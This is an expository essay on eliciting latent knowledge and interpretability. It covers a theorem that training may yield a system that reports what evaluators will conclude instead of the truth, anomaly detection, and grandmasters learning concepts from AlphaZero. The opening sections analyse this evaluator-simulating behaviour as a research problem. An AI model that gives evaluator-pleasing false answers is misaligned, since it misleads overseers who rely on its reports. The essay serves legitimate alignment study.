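### The impossibility theorem

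Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, state the problem mathematically. They use a causal influence diagram, a causal graph with extra nodes for a system's decisions and for the reward it receives in training. Each decision is an answer to a question about the value of one variable. Some variables are latent, meaning that the developers can't observe them, and the reward can't depend directly on these variables.

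They separate truthfulness from honesty. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value, and honest if it gives the value most probable according to the system's own causal model. In their example, a football referee relies on linesmen to judge whether a player is offside. If he wrongly believes that someone has bribed the linesmen, his causal graph lacks an arrow from the player's position to what they say, so he disregards their accurate reports and makes honest but false calls. An honest reporter can therefore pass on a mistaken causal structure.

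Friedl and colleagues use Richens and Everitt's theorem to prove that honesty and truthfulness coincide for a sufficiently capable system that has enough information to settle the question. Developers could then encourage honesty by rewarding correct answers, if they always knew which answers were correct.

#### When the evaluators are wrong, and when they are right

Suppose the developers want reports on whether the air pressure is low, and the evaluators check each report against a barometer that is wrong on 10 per cent of days. A system that has a better instrument and honestly reports the pressure gets their approval on 90 per cent of days, while one that reports what the evaluators will conclude gets it every day. Friedl and colleagues prove that if the evaluators make learnable mistakes of this kind in training, every system that does as well as possible simulates the evaluators.

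Their main theorem concerns evaluators who make no mistakes in training. Imagine that a technician checks the barometer every morning, so that it is always right while training lasts. After training, somebody holds the needle down on a day of normal pressure. An honest system reports normal pressure, and a simulator reports low pressure. The theorem states that if

- the reward follows the evaluators' best guess,
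- the evaluators are always right in training but would be wrong under some other conditions, and
- the training method is indifferent between all systems that do as well as possible in training,

then the method may produce a simulator instead of an honest system.

The proof compares the goal of giving the true value with the goal of giving the value that the evaluators will settle on. Both goals lead to the same answers in training, so a system that pursues either one earns the highest possible reward. A training method that favors neither system may produce either one. When the evaluators would be wrong, the answers differ, and the system that simulates the evaluators gives the false one.

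The conclusion follows quickly once the training method is assumed to be indifferent between solutions that fit the data equally well, so the argument depends mostly on that assumption. Real training methods do favour some of these solutions over others. They might favour translators if reading an answer off the predictor is simpler than simulating a person, or simulators if it isn't. The theorem gives no probability for either. It does show that right answers in training can't guarantee an honest system, so developers need some other reason to expect one. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems without goals of their own, such as Scientist AI.

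#### Methods that look inside

The theorem is about training that depends only on what a system does. Friedl and colleagues leave feedback based on a network's internals to future work. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* outlines one such approach, which would check whether the diamond appears in the predicted footage for the normal reason. Normally the diamond appears on camera because it has stayed where it was, and its atoms hold their arrangement against small disturbances. If a robber replaced it with an atom-for-atom copy, the footage would be the same, but that explanation would no longer apply.

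This requires less than a full translation. People would only have to know that the usual causes did not produce the picture, not what the robber did. However, someone has to identify the normal reason inside a large network, and a harmless plan might also work in an unusual way. The difficulties with editing networks apply here too, because the reason researchers find can be partly their own construction.

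#### When there is no shared vocabulary

Friedl and colleagues assume that the system and the developers use the same set of variables, each with its own name. This leaves out part of the original problem, which is that people and machines may divide the world differently. If a predictor represents LDL and HDL separately and a doctor asks about total cholesterol, the reporter can easily translate by adding the two. But if the predictor tracks only the total and the doctor asks about LDL, nothing inside the predictor corresponds to LDL. Friedl and colleagues wonder what an honest answer would be in such a case. Natural latents would guarantee that a translation exists for some variables, but not that anyone can find it.

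The theorem also covers only questions about the values of variables, such as "Is the pressure low?", and not questions about what causes what, such as "Does the barometer bring storms?" There is little reason to expect causal questions to be easier, since evaluators would have to judge the answers by their own causal beliefs.

*Automated Discoveries, Understanding, and Semantic Opacity* (2022) calls a model semantically opaque if scientists cannot translate its output into scientific concepts without making theoretical assumptions about the subject they are using the model to understand. Suppose a network sorts patients into five groups that match no known diagnosis. Doctors would need a theory of what a disease is and how it produces symptoms to decide whether the patients in a group share a new disease or merely went to the same hospital. According to the abstract, techniques for making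 models more interpretable are not well suited to this problem.

### Understanding storms without understanding the network

People may not need to translate a network to learn from it. Sullivan argues in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* that link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to a phenomenon, does more to stop scientists from understanding the phenomenon through the model than the model's opacity does.

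She starts with an easily understood model by the economist Thomas Schelling, in which two kinds of coin sit on a checkerboard. If more than 70 per cent of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest free square. After several rounds the board is segregated, even though the rule lets coins stay where they are in a minority. The model explains how segregation could arise from mild individual preferences. Whether it did arise that way in a real city depends on evidence about why people move house, and more detail about individual coins would not help.

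Sullivan then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque. One classifies photographs of moles. Doctors already have extensive evidence that a mole's appearance is connected with melanoma, so the network can help them understand why a particular mole needs a biopsy, at least on white skin, which most of its training photographs showed.

The "deep patient" network predicts dozens of illnesses from medical records, but it predicted uncomplicated diabetes unexpectedly poorly. Its developers suspected that tests for diabetes are too routine to distinguish the patients who will develop it. This suggests that the network relies partly on doctors' decisions to order tests, not just on signs of disease.

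The last network predicts people's sexual orientation from photographs on dating websites. Given five pictures of each person, it correctly identified which of two men was gay in 91 per cent of cases, and which of two women in 83 per cent. Its developers said the result supported a theory about prenatal hormones. But the network also used grooming and the conventions of profile pictures, which have nothing to do with hormones. Even an accurate and fully transparent network would not have supported the theory.

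This is a persuasive reason to think that seeing how the network works would not be enough. A complete account of the rival barometer model, for instance, would reveal its arrow from barometer to storm but would not help people understand the weather. It is less clear that opacity and missing evidence are separate problems. Scientists know a great deal about how wolves differ from dogs, but that knowledge does not help with a classifier that recognises wolves by the snow behind them. Sullivan accepts that people need a rough idea of what a network relies on, and thinks they can get it from indirect methods, such as maps that highlight the most influential parts of an image.

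Some philosophers reply that her conclusion holds only for an undemanding sort of understanding that doesn't require an explanation. Doctors who use the mole classifier, for example, may see which moles look dangerous, but a mole's appearance is a sign of cancer, not its cause. Jensen (2026), in *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty*, questions the comparison with toy models like Schelling's and treats machine-learning models as phenomenological models, which capture how a phenomenon behaves without describing what produces it. On that view, more evidence for the link would not turn the network into an explanation.

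Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, later argued that the more harm a wrong conclusion could do, the better people must validate the model against the world and the more they must know about how it works. By this standard, using a model to choose a treatment requires more validation and more knowledge of the model than using one to decide whether to carry an umbrella.

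### Dominoes, proofs and Bohr's atom

Suppose a reporter did work, and could truthfully describe every state in a network's world model and every rule for how the states change. Gupta and Pruthi (2026) argue in *Beyond World Models* that understanding requires more than this. They ask whether a world model would give an AI system human-like understanding, and they don't claim that AI systems are incapable of it. But their examples apply equally to a person who has only the reporter's descriptions.

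Douglas Hofstadter imagined a computer built of dominoes that spring back up after they fall. To test whether 641 is prime, someone places 641 dominoes in a row and tips the first. If the machine finds a divisor, a certain line of dominoes falls. For 641, that line stays standing. The explanation people want is that 641 is prime, but a world model of the dominoes can explain the standing line only in terms of neighbouring dominoes that didn't fall, then their neighbours, and so on.

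Their second example is mathematical proof, where the "states" are statements and the "transitions" are steps of logic. Henri Poincaré remarked that most people who have checked every step still want to know why the steps come in that order. Gupta and Pruthi cite a one-sentence proof by Don Zagier that every prime that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4 is the sum of two squares. For the prime 13, the proof considers all the ways to write

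x² + 4yz = 13

with positive whole numbers. There are three: (1, 1, 3), (1, 3, 1) and (3, 1, 1). A complicated rule pairs off all the solutions except one, which shows that their number is odd. Swapping y and z also pairs off solutions, and because the number is odd, at least one solution must be left over. That solution has y equal to z. Here it is (3, 1, 1), so 13 = 3² + 2². Anyone can verify the complicated rule, but verification doesn't reveal how somebody thought of it or why the proof needs it.

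Their last example is Niels Bohr's theory of the atom, in which electrons can occupy only certain orbits. Karl Popper held that nobody understands this theory without knowing the problem it was meant to solve. The problem was that heated elements give off light only at certain frequencies, which Bohr explained by proposing that electrons jump between orbits. A person could picture these jumps perfectly and still not know why Bohr proposed them.

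One reply is that a world model could include richer states, such as "641 is prime". Gupta and Pruthi answer that if any abstraction can count as a state, no failure of understanding could count against the world-model view, so the view would explain nothing.

That answer is too hasty for the domino example, because "the number is prime" is a higher-level variable that people can test by intervening. If someone changes the input from 641 dominoes to 643, which is also prime, many dominoes will behave differently but the divisor line will stay up, whereas with 642 it will fall. A model that contains primality correctly predicts both results, and would be wrong if the machine tested for some other property. These predictions justify including primality in the model. This argument works less well for the Zagier and Bohr examples, because knowing why a step is natural or what problem a theory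 solves need not change any prediction about numbers or atoms.

Being unable to check a model's causal account may not matter to someone who wants to use the model. A harbour master can respond correctly to a barometer reading without knowing the reasons behind the theory of air pressure. It matters more to someone who has to improve the theory or notice when it no longer applies.

### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

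There is some direct evidence from chess that people can learn from a network that plays better than they do. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned the game by playing against itself, without human examples. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched the network's internals for ideas that human players lack and tried to teach them to four grandmasters. Three of the four were rated between 2700 and 2800, among the best players in the world.

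The researchers represented each concept as a direction in AlphaZero's activations. They looked for directions that distinguish the lines AlphaZero prefers from the alternatives it considers, and favoured those that use few activations. They kept a concept only if another network could learn it from examples and if it contained something missing from a comparable analysis of human games. In a separate check with chess themes that people had already named, strengthening a theme's direction inside AlphaZero made it solve more puzzles on that theme, which suggests that such directions can influence its play.

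No one translated the new concepts into words. Each grandmaster first tried to solve puzzles that illustrated three or four of them. The researchers then showed the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred moves and the lines it had calculated. Finally, the grandmaster tried new puzzles on the same concepts. With four puzzles per concept, the reported percentages correspond to these scores:

| Grandmaster | Before | After |
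|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

Together, the grandmasters went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24. One grandmaster found none of AlphaZero's moves in the first four puzzles on a concept and two of four afterwards. In one of the early puzzles, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a pawn advance that weakened Black's position, then retreated the bishop to the square where the grandmaster had moved it immediately. After seeing the line, the grandmaster called the idea clever and explained how the weakness could later help White.

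Another concept, which involved playing for space while a pawn or more behind, did not carry over. A grandmaster found the right move in an early puzzle but rejected AlphaZero's move in a later one because it seemed to let Black keep the extra material. Schut and colleagues speculate that players come to a position with fixed ideas of what matters, such as king safety, while AlphaZero weighs these considerations differently.

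The study is small, and the grandmaster who improved least solved one more puzzle than before. The later puzzles may have been easier, and no comparison group practised without AlphaZero's lines. An answer counted as correct only if it matched AlphaZero's move. The researchers noticed that some players mentioned that move in their comments but chose another, so the scores may understate what they learned. Based on the results and the players' comments, some of them probably learned something real, but the study doesn't show how much they learned or how long it lasted.

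Chess is also an unusually favourable case. AlphaZero plans with the rules of the game, which specify exactly what every move does, so nobody had to wonder whether it was wrong about a move's effects. A grandmaster who doubts an idea can play out the reply and see what happens. Chess therefore has almost no link uncertainty, in Sullivan's terms. If a medical network suggested an equally surprising treatment, doctors could learn to recognise when the network recommends it, just as the grandmasters learned to find AlphaZero's moves, but they would need a trial to find out whether the treatment works.

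### A representation that can be wrong

An interpretation is informative only if it could fail. Anyone who treats part of a network as representing air pressure has to accept that this part could misrepresent it. The interpreter therefore has to decide in advance which part represents pressure and what would count as an error. If the interpreter can switch to another part whenever the readings don't match the actual pressure, no result would count as an error, so no part of the network would represent pressure.

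The same applies to an arrow in a causal graph. The claim that the barometer brings storms has empirical content because a person can hold the needle down and count the storms. The claim that total cholesterol causes heart disease fails this requirement because total cholesterol has no single effect that a result could contradict.

People can be wrong about something they have not seen directly. In the nineteenth century, astronomers noticed that Uranus strayed from its expected orbit and inferred that an unseen planet was pulling on it. They could not check that cause, but they calculated where the planet should be. As Friedl and colleagues recount, Johann Galle found Neptune in September 1846, about one degree from the calculated position.
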